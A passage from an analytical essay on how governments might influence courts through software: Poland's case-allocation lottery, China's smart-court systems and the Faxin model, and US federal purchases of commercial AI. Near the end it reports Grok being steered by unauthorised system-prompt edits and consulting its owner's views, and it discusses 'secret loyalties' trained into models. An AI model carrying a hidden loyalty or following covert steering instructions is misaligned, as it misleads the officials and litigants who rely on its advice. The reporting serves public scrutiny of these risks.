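A draw also doesn't protect anyone from a steered advisor, which can influence whichever judge gets the case. With the 5-point pull assumed earlier, steering the advice would be worth twice as much to the government as the one loyal judge, if the judge who gets the case consults the advisor. Honest case allocation could therefore make control of the advisor more attractive.

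The Council of Europe's standard calls for cases to be assigned by objective criteria fixed in advance, but it does not require a lottery. *Development of Minimum Judicial Standards IV* (2014), from the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), adds that somebody must be able to review the allocation. A fixed rota could meet both requirements, but a lottery has the advantage of being unpredictable, so neither a litigant nor a court president can time a case to reach a particular judge.

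### How SLPS works

A Polish statute requires courts to allocate cases at random within each category, and in equal numbers. A judge may get a smaller share because of another post, work in another category, or another ground set by law. Duty judges, who cover a particular day, can receive cases without a draw. Under the justice minister's regulation, an IT tool based on a random number generator makes a separate draw for each court register. *S. (Modification de la formation de jugement)* (2024), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes these rules.

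In the simplest kind of weighted draw, a judge's chance of getting a case is that judge's share divided by the total of all the judges' shares. If four judges have full shares and a fifth has half a share, the fifth judge's chance is 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 11 per cent, and each of the others' is 22 per cent.

People can therefore change the odds without touching the generator. Somebody has to define the categories, record each judge's share and note who is available. If 18 of the 20 judges in the earlier example drop out of the pool, the loyal judge's chance rises from 5 to 50 per cent, even though the draw between the remaining two is random.

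SLPS assigns cases with a random number generator, which does not learn from past cases or predict how a judge will rule. Sources disagree on whether it is artificial intelligence. The CADE Project's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* calls it "AI-driven" and groups it with the judicial tools that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary on a Polish challenge to the system, doubts that the generator counts as an AI system and notes that the Act did not yet apply to the events in that case.

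Calling the software AI draws people's attention to the wrong risks, such as biases from training, which are a reasonable worry with an AI model. The software is a lottery, so people need to know who was in the draw, whether anybody ran it more than once, and who could alter the result.

### Getting a case away from the judge who drew it

In April 2018 a company sued a retailer in Warsaw for about 4.6 million zlotys, roughly €1 million. The system randomly assigned the case to Judge E.T., the vice-president of a commercial division. On the day of the hearing, in March 2019, E.T. was on leave at her own request. The division's president gave the case to the duty judge, J.K., who dismissed the claim six months later.

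The company appealed, arguing that the wrong judge had decided its case. The appeal court agreed that the replacement broke Polish law, which allows a change of judge only if the original judge cannot hear the case or faces a lasting obstacle. It also suspected the lower court of altering documents to cover up the mistakes.

The appeal court did not know why the lower court had made the change, but it described how someone could use the same method deliberately. A judge who has drawn a sensitive case could schedule the hearing for a day when she will be on leave. If the duty rota already shows who will replace her, she can choose her successor by choosing the date, even though SLPS has worked as it should. The appeal court called this a theoretical possibility, and nothing in the judgment shows that it happened here.

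A law of December 2019 had made this kind of manoeuvre safer by barring appeal courts from overturning a judgment on the ground that the lower court had broken the allocation rules. The Court of Justice held in November 2024 that EU law does not allow this blanket ban. If a country has rules on who hears a case, a court must be able to check whether anyone broke them. It must do so even without a request from the parties if there is serious doubt.

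The retailer and a regional prosecutor had defended the Polish position, arguing that the allocation rules were administrative, existed to share out work fairly, and could not give outsiders a way to exert influence. They were right that fair sharing was one purpose, since the statute requires equal shares. But the Court replied, citing *Hann-Invest*, that judges also need protection from influence within their own court.

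That influence can come indirectly from the government. Under the Polish statute, the court's president, or a judge the president authorises, decides whether to reassign a case to another judge. After the justice minister replaced court presidents en masse, the ministry for a time controlled the lottery and had picked many of the people who could make exceptions to it.

Courts can also take cases away from a judge in bulk. In 2021 the college of a regional court, one of its administrative bodies, reassigned about 70 of one judge's pending cases without warning or explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2025 that such a decision must follow objective, precise criteria and include reasons, as Wahl reported in *ECJ* (2025). Otherwise the college could use reassignment as a disguised punishment. If the withdrawal broke EU law, the national court has to set it aside,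 and the judge may keep the cases, according to a press release from the Court.

### The Rowicz case

SLPS was at issue in *Rowicz* (a fictitious name, in line with the Court of Justice's practice), which began with two appeals about late payments between businesses. SLPS had assigned the cases to a judge known as JD. The college of the Warsaw regional court released her from them, and SLPS drew a replacement. In February 2025 the regional court asked the Court of Justice whether a court composed in this way was still an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

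The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025) lists the regional court's objections. The court believed that the college had released JD arbitrarily, without meeting the conditions in Polish law, and that JD's replacement could not challenge the new allocation. It also objected that a member of the executive had developed the generator and written its rules. The source code was secret, and the only public information was a notice on an official website, so neither the judge nor the parties could check the software for mistakes or manipulation.

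The regional court also complained about the results. According to the CADE Project, the new draw had placed a disproportionate burden on one judge, although the law promises equal shares. People whose cases went to this judge could wait longer. The uneven workload is evidence of a badly designed or badly supervised system, but it does not show that anybody rigged the draw.

EU Law Radar considers the secrecy the most important issue for other countries, because many of them also allocate cases by software. It argues that courts normally presume an official procedure was regular until someone proves otherwise, which nobody can do if the procedure is hidden. It also points to *W.Ż.*, a 2021 judgment about an irregular judicial appointment, in which the Court held that a breach of fundamental rules could make a judge's order void if it gave people reasonable doubts about the judge's independence,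 even without proof of bias. Applying that test to SLPS could have exposed a great many Polish judgments to challenge.

Dean Spielmann, the Advocate General in the case, proposed a narrower answer in March 2026. An Advocate General advises the Court in a public opinion that does not bind it. Spielmann's proposal had three parts:

- EU law forbids legislation that lets a court's college take cases from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons, even if the judge agrees.
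- A country may allocate cases with a random number generator and no human involvement, provided that it has safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference.
- The judge need not have a personal right to challenge the allocation, as long as a court can review it in the case itself, at a party's request or on its own initiative.

Spielmann objected to the human decision that came before the draw. EU Law Radar puts the point more sharply, writing that a random draw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity". The litigants see a neutral draw and may never learn why their case had to be reassigned.

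The Court gave its judgment on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it accepted the new panel as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even though the judge concerned had no specific remedy against the reallocation. The newspaper adds that the Court wanted SLPS to follow transparent rules that prevent arbitrary application and interference by unauthorised people.

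According to the newspaper, the original judge, JD, had asked to be released. *Rowicz* differs from the case of the judge who lost 70 cases without warning, because nobody was punishing JD. But her consent does little to protect the litigants, since a judge who wants to avoid a politically awkward case, or to pass it to a colleague who will decide it differently, would also ask to be released. Spielmann would require criteria and reasons even when the judge agrees, which would protect litigants better than a rule that depended on the judge's wishes.

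The reported wording does not require the ministry to publish the source code, so the ministry could explain publicly how the lottery should work while keeping the program secret. The warning about unauthorised people applies more obviously to a hacker or a court clerk than to the ministry, whose staff presumably have permission to change the software. The 2024 judgment may be more useful to someone who suspects the ministry itself. If courts must be able to review whether the allocation rules were followed, a judge with serious doubts about a draw needs some way to examine it, perhaps by having an independent expert inspect the system in confidence.

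### How to check a lottery

The results alone can reveal a crude fraud. If a court with 20 judges allocates 100 sensitive cases at random, each judge should get five on average, and usually between about three and seven. Chance would very rarely give a particular judge 15, so that result would suggest rigging. But if the government cares about only one case, its favourite judge has a 5 per cent chance of getting it in an honest draw, and no statistical test can show whether the draw was honest.

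Publishing the code would help, but outsiders would also need to know that the courts were running the published version and that nobody had tampered with the list of judges. Many programs produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the result in advance. An insider who could repeat the draw in secret could keep going until it produced the name they wanted. With 20 judges, this would take 20 attempts on average, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the code.

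SLPS produces a report of each draw, which the Warsaw court mentions in its questions. The report can show which judge was selected, but it is weak evidence of how many draws took place unless the system also keeps a complete log that its operators cannot edit.

A court could avoid most of these problems by making the draw repeatable. It would first publish the eligible judges, their shares and a formula for turning a number into a name. The number would then come from a source that neither the court nor the ministry controls, such as the next day's national lottery. Any litigant could repeat the calculation without trusting the ministry's software. Repeating it would not show whether a judge had dropped off the list for a good reason, so the court would need to record those reasons too.

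Allocating cases is about as simple a task as a ministry could give to software, yet Poland's judges still had to go to court in Luxembourg over whether anyone could inspect it. An AI advisor would be much harder to check. The results of a fair lottery follow a known pattern, and if a draw can be repeated, it has a single correct result. A close case has no single correct answer to compare the model's advice with, and an expert with full access to the model might still miss a bias that someone had trained into it.

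### The 2025 change, and a court with two leaderships

The Law and Justice party introduced SLPS while it governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. The system deserves some credit for limiting court presidents' power to choose judges for particular cases, a power that Hungary's lower courts still have. A government that wanted to control every case would have had little reason to create a lottery. But the party's majority also passed the 2019 law that stopped appeal courts from correcting breaches of the allocation rules.

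Donald Tusk's government inherited control of SLPS and the regulation that governs it from its predecessor. On 29 September 2025 the justice minister amended the regulation. The president and the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates judges, challenged the changes before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Council complained that the minister had failed to consult it as the law required and had ignored two earlier Tribunal judgments.

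On 12 November, a panel of three judges ruled unanimously against much of the amendment. The Constitutional Tribunal's *Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules of Procedure* (2025) describes the amendment as a departure from the random draw that the statute requires. The panel found that two provisions conflicted with the statute's rule on random allocation and another with its rule on changing judges. It held that several other provisions breached both the statute and the constitution.

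There is a reasonable case for relaxing the draw. The Warsaw court had complained that SLPS overloaded some judges while others had too little to do, and European standards allow other objective methods. But Parliament had chosen random allocation, and a minister should not be able to undo that choice by regulation, even if the new rules are better. A minister who can loosen the draw to make the courts more efficient could use the same power to help a friend, and neither use would require altering the software.

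The government's strongest reply is that in December 2025, five weeks after the ruling on case allocation, the Court of Justice held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law (*Commission v Poland*, in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025*, 2026). Jaraczewski and Pech go further in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), describing the Tribunal as a body "masquerading" as a constitutional court. This lack of independence is a good reason to give the Tribunal's rulings less authority, but it does not make the minister's regulation compatible with the statute. An independent court could also have decided that question against the government.

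The dispute over the Tribunal has since worsened. On 30 October 2026 a group of judges elected by the current parliament announced that one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, had taken charge. She ordered the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, to stop performing his duties, along with the vice-president, Bartłomiej Sochański, who had presided over the case-allocation ruling. Święczkowski called the new leaders usurpers. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said they had seized a constitutional body by force. Tusk replied that parliament had lawfully elected the new judges, that Nawrocki had refused to swear some of them in, and that Święczkowski had kept them from working. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026), the European Commission said that the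 Polish parliament has the right to appoint the Tribunal's judges.

One of the new group's first concerns was how the Tribunal assigns its cases. On 4 December eight of its judges adopted a resolution stating that many earlier panels had not followed the statutory rules. They decided that the president should assign the waiting cases to judges in alphabetical order, taking account of each case's type and date of arrival. The president may depart from this order when choosing the judge who prepares a case, but only exceptionally and with specific reasons (Rzeczpospolita).

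An alphabetical list needs no software, and anyone can check whether the president has followed it, but it is predictable. An applicant could time a new case to reach a favoured judge. Applicants can't do this with cases that have already arrived, but whoever sorts those cases by type and chooses where in the alphabet to start can work out which judge will get each one before announcing the order.

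## China: a state-built model and software that checks judgments

Software in Chinese courts affects how judges decide cases, unlike Poland's, which affects who hears them. Programs find similar cases for judges, flag unusual draft judgments to their superiors and increasingly write the drafts.

China shows what a state can build when it wants a shared advisor for its courts. It cannot show how an independent judiciary comes under such an advisor's influence, because Chinese courts do not claim to be independent of the Communist Party. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, describes courts that settle ordinary disputes by legal rules but also protect social stability and carry out the central government's policies. The party-state leaves most cases to the law but keeps the power to step in when its own interests are at stake. Vincze describes a similar arrangement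 in Hungary, but in China it is official doctrine.

Most intervention in cases happens inside the court. A panel of judges reports a difficult case to a meeting of its division, which may pass it to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body. The court's leaders are Party members with political responsibilities, so no outside official needs to contact the judge. Reforms since 2014 have made judges more answerable for their own judgments but kept their leaders' power to supervise them. Papagianneas argues that "smart courts", the official name for digitised courts, help to reconcile this accountability with supervision. Judges handle routine cases by the rules, and software picks out the cases in which a leader may want to intervene.

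In *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, Papagianneas and Junius (2023) think that reducing judges' discretion may be one of the aims of this technology, whereas Western researchers often treat it as an unfortunate side effect. They analysed official policy documents and found that fairness in them mostly means consistent procedure, which is valued because it serves the Party's wider goals.

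### From the search to the draft

A judge is likely to encounter the software first when searching for precedents. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued guidance on searching for similar cases, which the Library of Congress's *China* (2020) summarises. A judge must search if the law is unclear, if someone has proposed sending the case to a judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, or if the court president or a division head demands it. The judge first searches the Supreme People's Court's "Guiding Cases", then its other judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the judge's own court and the one directly above. The search ends at the first level with a match. Judges "should refer to" a Guiding Case, but other precedents are only for consideration.

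The duty to search therefore applies only to some cases, though a court president can impose it in any case. Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, examined more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and found that the mandatory search had substantially widened the influence of past cases. In November 2021 the Supreme People's Court extended the duty to more of its own cases, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*.

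Litigants see little of this. The judge records the search in a report for the case file, including the platform used and how the results affected the case. But Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) explains that trial reports are confidential. If a party cites a Guiding Case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to that case and why. If a party cites any other precedent, the judge can respond in conversation. So a lawyer can put forward helpful cases but cannot check whether the judge's own list left out better ones.

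Software often draws up the list of similar cases. The high court of Jiangxi province has an "e-assistant" that indexes scanned files, checks whether the parties are involved in related lawsuits, and automatically sends the judge similar cases and relevant laws (Papagianneas (2021), *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*). Somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Two thefts may involve similar amounts but quite different motives, and a program that matches cases by amount will hide the difference. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), a study based on fieldwork and official documents, reports that court authorities often set the definition internally, without any basis in law.

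Once the judge has a draft, other software compares it with earlier rulings. The Diplomat (2019) reported that courts were already trying an "abnormal judgment warning," which went automatically to the judge's superiors and mainly covered criminal sentences. The systems in Luo's study also check drafts against administrative guidelines, and some propose corrections. The judge must justify any departure to the court's leaders before proceeding. Unlike the Judges' Letters, these alerts arrive while the judge can still change the result. One provincial high court described the change as moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person," a description that satisfied Luo.

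The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, went further and built a platform for supervising judges throughout a case. Many judges there had resisted supervision because they wanted to try cases independently, while senior officials worried that supervising them would look like illegitimate interference. The platform made supervision routine. Each court chooses in advance which kinds of case the system should flag. The system alerts a higher court, and a person there decides whether the case needs attention and, if so, uses the platform to guide the lower court. If a judge takes a step that breaks the rules, the system can freeze the case until the court president allows it to continue.

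The platform logs all of this, so guidance that used to be informal now leaves a record. That could restrain court presidents as well as judges. In Hungary, a president could quietly influence a case by adjusting the allocation of work, but in Yibin a higher court could see the intervention, though the litigants could not. Papagianneas takes this description from a court official's report, so it shows how the platform is supposed to work, and he says his 2023 study does not examine how judges use such systems.

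The last tool writes the judgment. Luo describes experimental systems that can draft an entire opinion, from the facts to the verdict, using preset templates. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called it "multiple-choice justice" because they had little room to add their own views. Luo also found judges who started with a recommended outcome and then looked for precedents to support it.

Courts report large time savings. According to the Blavatnik School of Government (2025), the high court of Hainan province says that drafting takes 70 per cent less time for judgments and 90 per cent less for procedural documents. Speeding up procedural documents is a gain, since nobody's rights depend on a judge drafting a summons personally. Speeding up judgments is riskier, because judges often discover flaws in their reasoning by writing it out.

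### The claim that judges must explain every refusal

A common claim is that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its recommendation. It spread through news coverage of an engineering paper, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), and sounded official because the paper's lead author ran the Supreme People's Court's information centre.

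The paper describes software that recommends laws and similar cases, helps to draft documents and corrects errors in them. It mentions no duty to consult AI or to explain a refusal. News reports seem to have exaggerated other parts of the paper too. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen's article in the South China Morning Post, says that the system alters perceived human errors in a verdict. The paper refers only to "intelligent error correction for judicial documents", which might be little more than proofreading.

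A uniform national duty would also have been hard to enforce through software in 2022. Xu and colleagues explain that each court had to pay for its own systems, so the country had tens of thousands of them, built and managed separately. The 2020 guidance required a search report only in certain cases, and only some courts made judges justify departures to their leaders. In those courts, having to justify departures may be nearly as effective as the rumoured national rule, but nobody seems to have counted how many courts require it.

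### Faxin, the Supreme People's Court's own model

China long had many separate court software systems but no single shared advisor. Private companies supplied much of the software. Alibaba, for example, developed an AI assistant for a district court in Hangzhou in 2019. A Chinese law professor whom Chen quotes warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its own large language model, Faxin. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) gives the fullest account of it in English. The developers trained it on four databases:

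- China Judgements Online holds almost 160 million court decisions.
- The People's Court Case Database, which opened in February 2024, contains cases that the courts have selected and edited.
- A legal reference service, also called Faxin, contains laws, official documents, cases and academic writing.
- Legal Answers Net is an internal service that gives court staff guidance on applying the law.

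The first database is an enormous collection of what judges have done, good and bad. The second and fourth give court authorities more control, because they choose the cases in the second and decide who may answer questions in the fourth. The developers have not published how they weighted the four databases.

The People's Court Press, the judiciary's publishing house, managed the project. A laboratory at Tsinghua University developed the model with ModelBest, a company that Tsinghua founded. They used ModelBest's MiniCPM, which Sprick traces to Alibaba's Qwen. ModelBest's investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai. A judge who asks Faxin a question therefore relies on the work of at least two companies, a university and a publisher. But no foreign company is involved, and the Chinese state has power over all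 of these organisations.

The marketing material says Faxin "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". A 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court requires judicial AI to follow the "Socialist Core Values", an official list of Party-approved principles, throughout its development and use. National rules from 2023 impose the same requirement on AI-generated content in general.

The model's politics are announced openly, so everyone in China knows whose values it is supposed to have. This differs from the hidden steering that would worry a European litigant most, but a litigant in China still cannot tell how those values affected the advice in a particular case, because the litigant cannot see the judge's question or the model's answer. The values probably have no effect in a dispute over a faulty boiler, but they might in one over compensation for seized land.

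Sprick could not establish how the developers had tested Faxin. Chinese universities and laboratories have built several safety tests for language models, including one from Tsinghua that uses nearly 15,000 queries to check how models handle sensitive topics such as politics and religion. Such tests can show that a model avoids forbidden statements, but they are much less useful for detecting whether it favours a state-owned company over a small supplier in a contract case, because it could do so without saying anything politically sensitive.

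LawBench, a Chinese test of legal skill, comes closer to a judge's work. The models it covers predicted sentences and calculated criminal damages well, but did much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it accurately. Faxin's results are not available. The models tested may be well behind current ones, so their low scores are poor evidence of how well the tools judges use today perform.

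### How many judges use the software

Sprick cites the court system's own figures from an official 2023 report, in which more than 97 per cent of Chinese courts used software that automatically suggests cases, 98 per cent used generative AI and 91 per cent used sentencing tools. These are percentages of courts, so a court where one clerk tried a chatbot might count as much as one that uses it in every trial. Courts also have a reason to overstate their use, because the Supreme People's Court has graded them on their progress in building smart courts since 2017. Xu and colleagues report that the national score rose from 72 that year to 88 in 2020, then fell to 84 in 2021 under stricter criteria.

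Courts in Shenzhen, a technology centre of 17 million people, launched an AI system on 28 June 2024, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). It now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing a claim to drafting documents. The average judge in the city handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province (Zheng, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*).

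That is a rise of 50 per cent from a base of 495. But Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, had reported earlier that the city's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. From that base, the rise would be about 25 per cent. The two figures may cover different things or different years. The number of cases per judge also depends on how many people sue and how many hours judges work, so the software may explain only part of the rise.

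Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported that the system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases in the two years to September 2026. If the courts handled at least 700,000 cases a year, that was fewer than half of their cases. "Assisted" could mean anything from typing a notice to proposing a verdict.

Zheng reported in June 2026 that the system would spread to dozens more cities. By September the Supreme People's Court had built the system's functions into the national case-management platform, and 23 local courts in 11 provinces were trying them out. This is still a small share of China's courts, but a change to the national platform could reach every court connected to it, unlike a change to one of the thousands of local systems that came before.

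Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, warned in his March 2026 report to the national legislature that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness. He said that AI must remain an assistant and that only judges could bear responsibility for judgments (Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026)). The court had laid down the same principle in 2022.

Making judges solely responsible should encourage them to check the machine's work, but deviation alerts work against this. A Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year has to finish about three every working day. Departing from the usual result takes extra time, because the judge has to write an explanation, and it attracts a superior's attention. If the judgment later proves wrong, the judge will also have ignored a warning. Sprick adds that AI can seem to share the responsibility for a difficult decision, which may make it most attractive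 in politically sensitive cases.

The Supreme People's Court is now drafting national rules on AI-assisted adjudication. The court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) describes two meetings that Zhang chaired in November 2026 to discuss them. By then the court was piloting its own model, presumably Faxin or a successor, in some intermediate and local courts. Participants in the meetings agreed that judges must lead and that courts must not pursue efficiency at the expense of quality. Some suggested ethical testing before a system goes live and monitoring while it runs. One asked the court to consult more front-line judges.

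The guests included representatives of at least 11 central bodies, among them the Party commission that oversees the courts, the national prosecutor's office and the police ministry. The court also names two practising lawyers among the guests. Prosecutors and police, who are on one side of every criminal case, thus had far more say than the defence in the rules for an advisor to the judge.

### The case for central software

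Chinese officials have respectable reasons for wanting this software. Courts in different places give different answers to the same question, and judges have far too many cases. Officials also sincerely believe that technology can make justice more scientific. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation on the reforms, describes this belief as the main ideological motive for them. At the November meetings, one participant argued that building the official case database and answer service into the system would give litigants in different regions equally good judgments.

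Central software could protect judges from local officials. Until recently, most local governments in China controlled their courts' money and staff, and used this power to help local companies. *Judicial Institution, Local Protection and Market Segmentation* cites a survey by the Supreme People's Court in which more than 68 per cent of judges named such local protection as a major cause of unfair decisions. A judge under such control is not independent to begin with, so a tool that moves power to Beijing may make some judgments fairer.

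There is good evidence that moving power to the centre has helped correct local bias, though it concerns institutions, not software. From 2015 the Supreme People's Court opened six circuit tribunals outside Beijing, which answer to the court and not to local Party committees. *Judicial Institution, Local Protection and Market Segmentation* examines 3,513 commercial judgments. Plaintiffs in China normally have to sue where the defendant is based, so local bias should make them lose more often. Among plaintiffs whose cases reached a retrial before a circuit tribunal, 30 per cent had won at first instance and 26 per cent on appeal, but 72 per cent won at the retrial. Retrials are for cases with signs of a serious error, so these figures do not show how often local judgments in general are wrong. After allowing for other differences, the study estimates that the tribunals strengthened the correction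 of local bias by 16.6 per cent.

A second reform took control of local courts' budgets and appointments away from local governments. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing the Economic Impact of Judicial Centralization in China*, a summary of work by four economists, reports that local bias then declined and investment from other areas rose by 11.2 per cent. But companies with ties to the provincial or central government lost none of their advantage. The economists describe the reform as centralisation, not as a move to the rule of law.

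Software might work in a similar way. If a mayor presses a judge to favour a local factory, the judge can point out that the draft would trigger an alert at a higher court. This works only if someone outside the locality controls the alerts. In Yibin each court chose which cases to flag, so a court president who was close to the mayor could leave the factory's cases off the list.

Precedents are another difficulty, because judges search the past decisions of their own court as well as those of higher ones. If a county court has favoured the local factory for ten years, the software may treat that as normal and flag the first judge who rules for an outsider. A national model that gives priority to central precedents would be less likely to do this. But it would also give Beijing the most influence, and a judge hearing a case against the central government or a company it owns would have no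 higher authority to turn to.

### Did the judgments change?

The best outcome data come from "206", a system that Shanghai's courts and prosecutors use in criminal cases. It analyses more than 50 factors, from a suspect's job to whether the victim has forgiven them, and uses past verdicts to recommend a sentence. Using data from Shanghai's prosecutors, Wu and Lin (2026) found in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with the system's help, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Cases with AI assistance also took 23 per cent less time.

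At least three things could explain the gap of about 10 points. Judges may be deferring to the software. Prosecutors may have become better at predicting what judges would do anyway, since the system learns from judges' past verdicts, in which case no sentence has changed. Or prosecutors may have used it more in easy cases. Cases were not randomly assigned to receive assistance, so comparing those with and without it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

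The evidence of influence is stronger for prosecutors than for judges. In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts called for a different one. This matters because 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases now involve a defendant who admits guilt in return for leniency. A prosecutor can show the defendant the prediction and offer to recommend a sentence at the lower end of the range in return for a guilty plea. The software may therefore have influenced both the prosecutor and the defendant before the judge sees the file.

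Defence lawyers cannot access 206 and often do not know that prosecutors have used it. The suppliers treat its algorithms as trade secrets. Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial view before consulting AI and that the defence get access to the same tools. Neither change would require new technology. They also report some benefits, including signs of less arbitrary detention and more consistent sentences. Greater consistency changes outcomes, perhaps for the better, but a system that learned from overly harsh sentences would make new sentences consistently too harsh.

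The other evidence is less direct. Luo's account of judges who write to the template and avoid unusual reasoning is detailed and plausible, and comes partly from the people concerned. But judges who dislike new software might exaggerate its power, and others might blame it for decisions that their court's leaders would have demanded anyway. Papagianneas relies mainly on projects that the judiciary chose as models, which show the judiciary's ambitions better than its ordinary practice. No study cited here shows how often an alert made a judge change a verdict.

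China would be an unusually good place to test this. Courts installed their systems at different times, which would allow the same kind of comparison that Ash and colleagues made for the Manne seminars. Researchers could compare how widely sentences for similar thefts varied in each court before and after it introduced alerts. They could also compare the 23 courts now testing the national system with similar courts still waiting for it. The systems' logs would allow an even better test, because they should show the draft before the alert and the judgment after it, but only the courts have them.

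Such a study could draw on millions of published judgments, but it would miss cases involving national security, which courts do not publish. This gap is serious because the Party is most likely to care about the results of those cases.

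## The United States: a few private models across many public offices

American officials mostly buy AI models from the companies that sell to everybody else, whereas China's Supreme People's Court commissioned its own. As a result, all three branches of the federal government now use the same handful of private models. The government has power over these companies as a customer and regulator, so it too could come to control the models.

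### Which offices use which models

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, signed agreements for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, entire departments have given models like these to all their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents. In September xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered its model Grok for 42 cents over 18 months.

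Congressional offices largely use the same commercial AI products as the public. The House of Representatives began offering Microsoft's Copilot to up to 6,000 staff in autumn 2025, and the Senate cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work in March 2026. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so an office that uses Copilot and one that uses ChatGPT may be getting advice from the same underlying model. Staff use the tools for routine background research, bill summaries and first drafts of memos. A first draft often determines which options a member of Congress can choose from.

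The GSA's agreement with Anthropic also covered the judiciary, though this does not show that judges took up the offer. Interim guidance from the federal courts' administrative office in July 2025 allowed judges and their staff to use AI, warned them against delegating decisions to it, and left much of the detail to individual courts. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, calls the options open to judges unsatisfactory and proposes a secure, judiciary-controlled environment for testing the leading models.

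Some AI use in the courts involves no official purchase, so a count of licences would miss it. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley released letters from two federal judges who had withdrawn orders full of errors. One judge's intern had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy, and the other's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool.

Researchers at Northwestern University asked a random sample of 502 federal judges about their use of AI and reported the results in early 2026. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60 per cent used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about 22 per cent did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

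### Grok and its owner's opinions

On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

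xAI confirmed that one edit to the standing instructions had changed Grok's answers to the public within hours. It did not say who made the edit. Many people suspected Musk, or an employee hoping to please him, because Musk grew up in South Africa and had often made similar claims about the treatment of white farmers. They inferred this from motive, and xAI's statement neither supports it nor rules it out.

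In a similar episode in February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. Two such changes in three months, both on subjects Musk cared about, are good evidence of weak controls but much weaker evidence that xAI's leaders ordered them.

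The May edit was also badly done, and users noticed it because Grok talked about South Africa when they had asked about sport. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South African asylum claims would have been much harder to notice, and it would have reached the officials who decide those claims.

No one has shown that the July episode involved such an instruction. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users who read the displayed outline of its reasoning saw it searching X for Musk's posts before answering some political questions. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced this by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk.

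xAI's explanation was that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so as to match the company's view. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. Its account is plausible and agrees with Willison's own guess, but outsiders could not inspect the training to confirm it.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, appear to be referring to this episode when they write that a deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The searches establish that the model did this, but not that it had a secret loyalty, which somebody would have had to instil deliberately. The searches also made the behaviour easy to see. Had the model absorbed Musk's opinions in training, it could have given the same answers without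 searching.

The government kept buying AI models. On 14 July, six days after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and the day before xAI explained the searches, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The GSA's deal for Grok followed in September. By June 2026 the Defense Department was testing xAI's models, among others, for use on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

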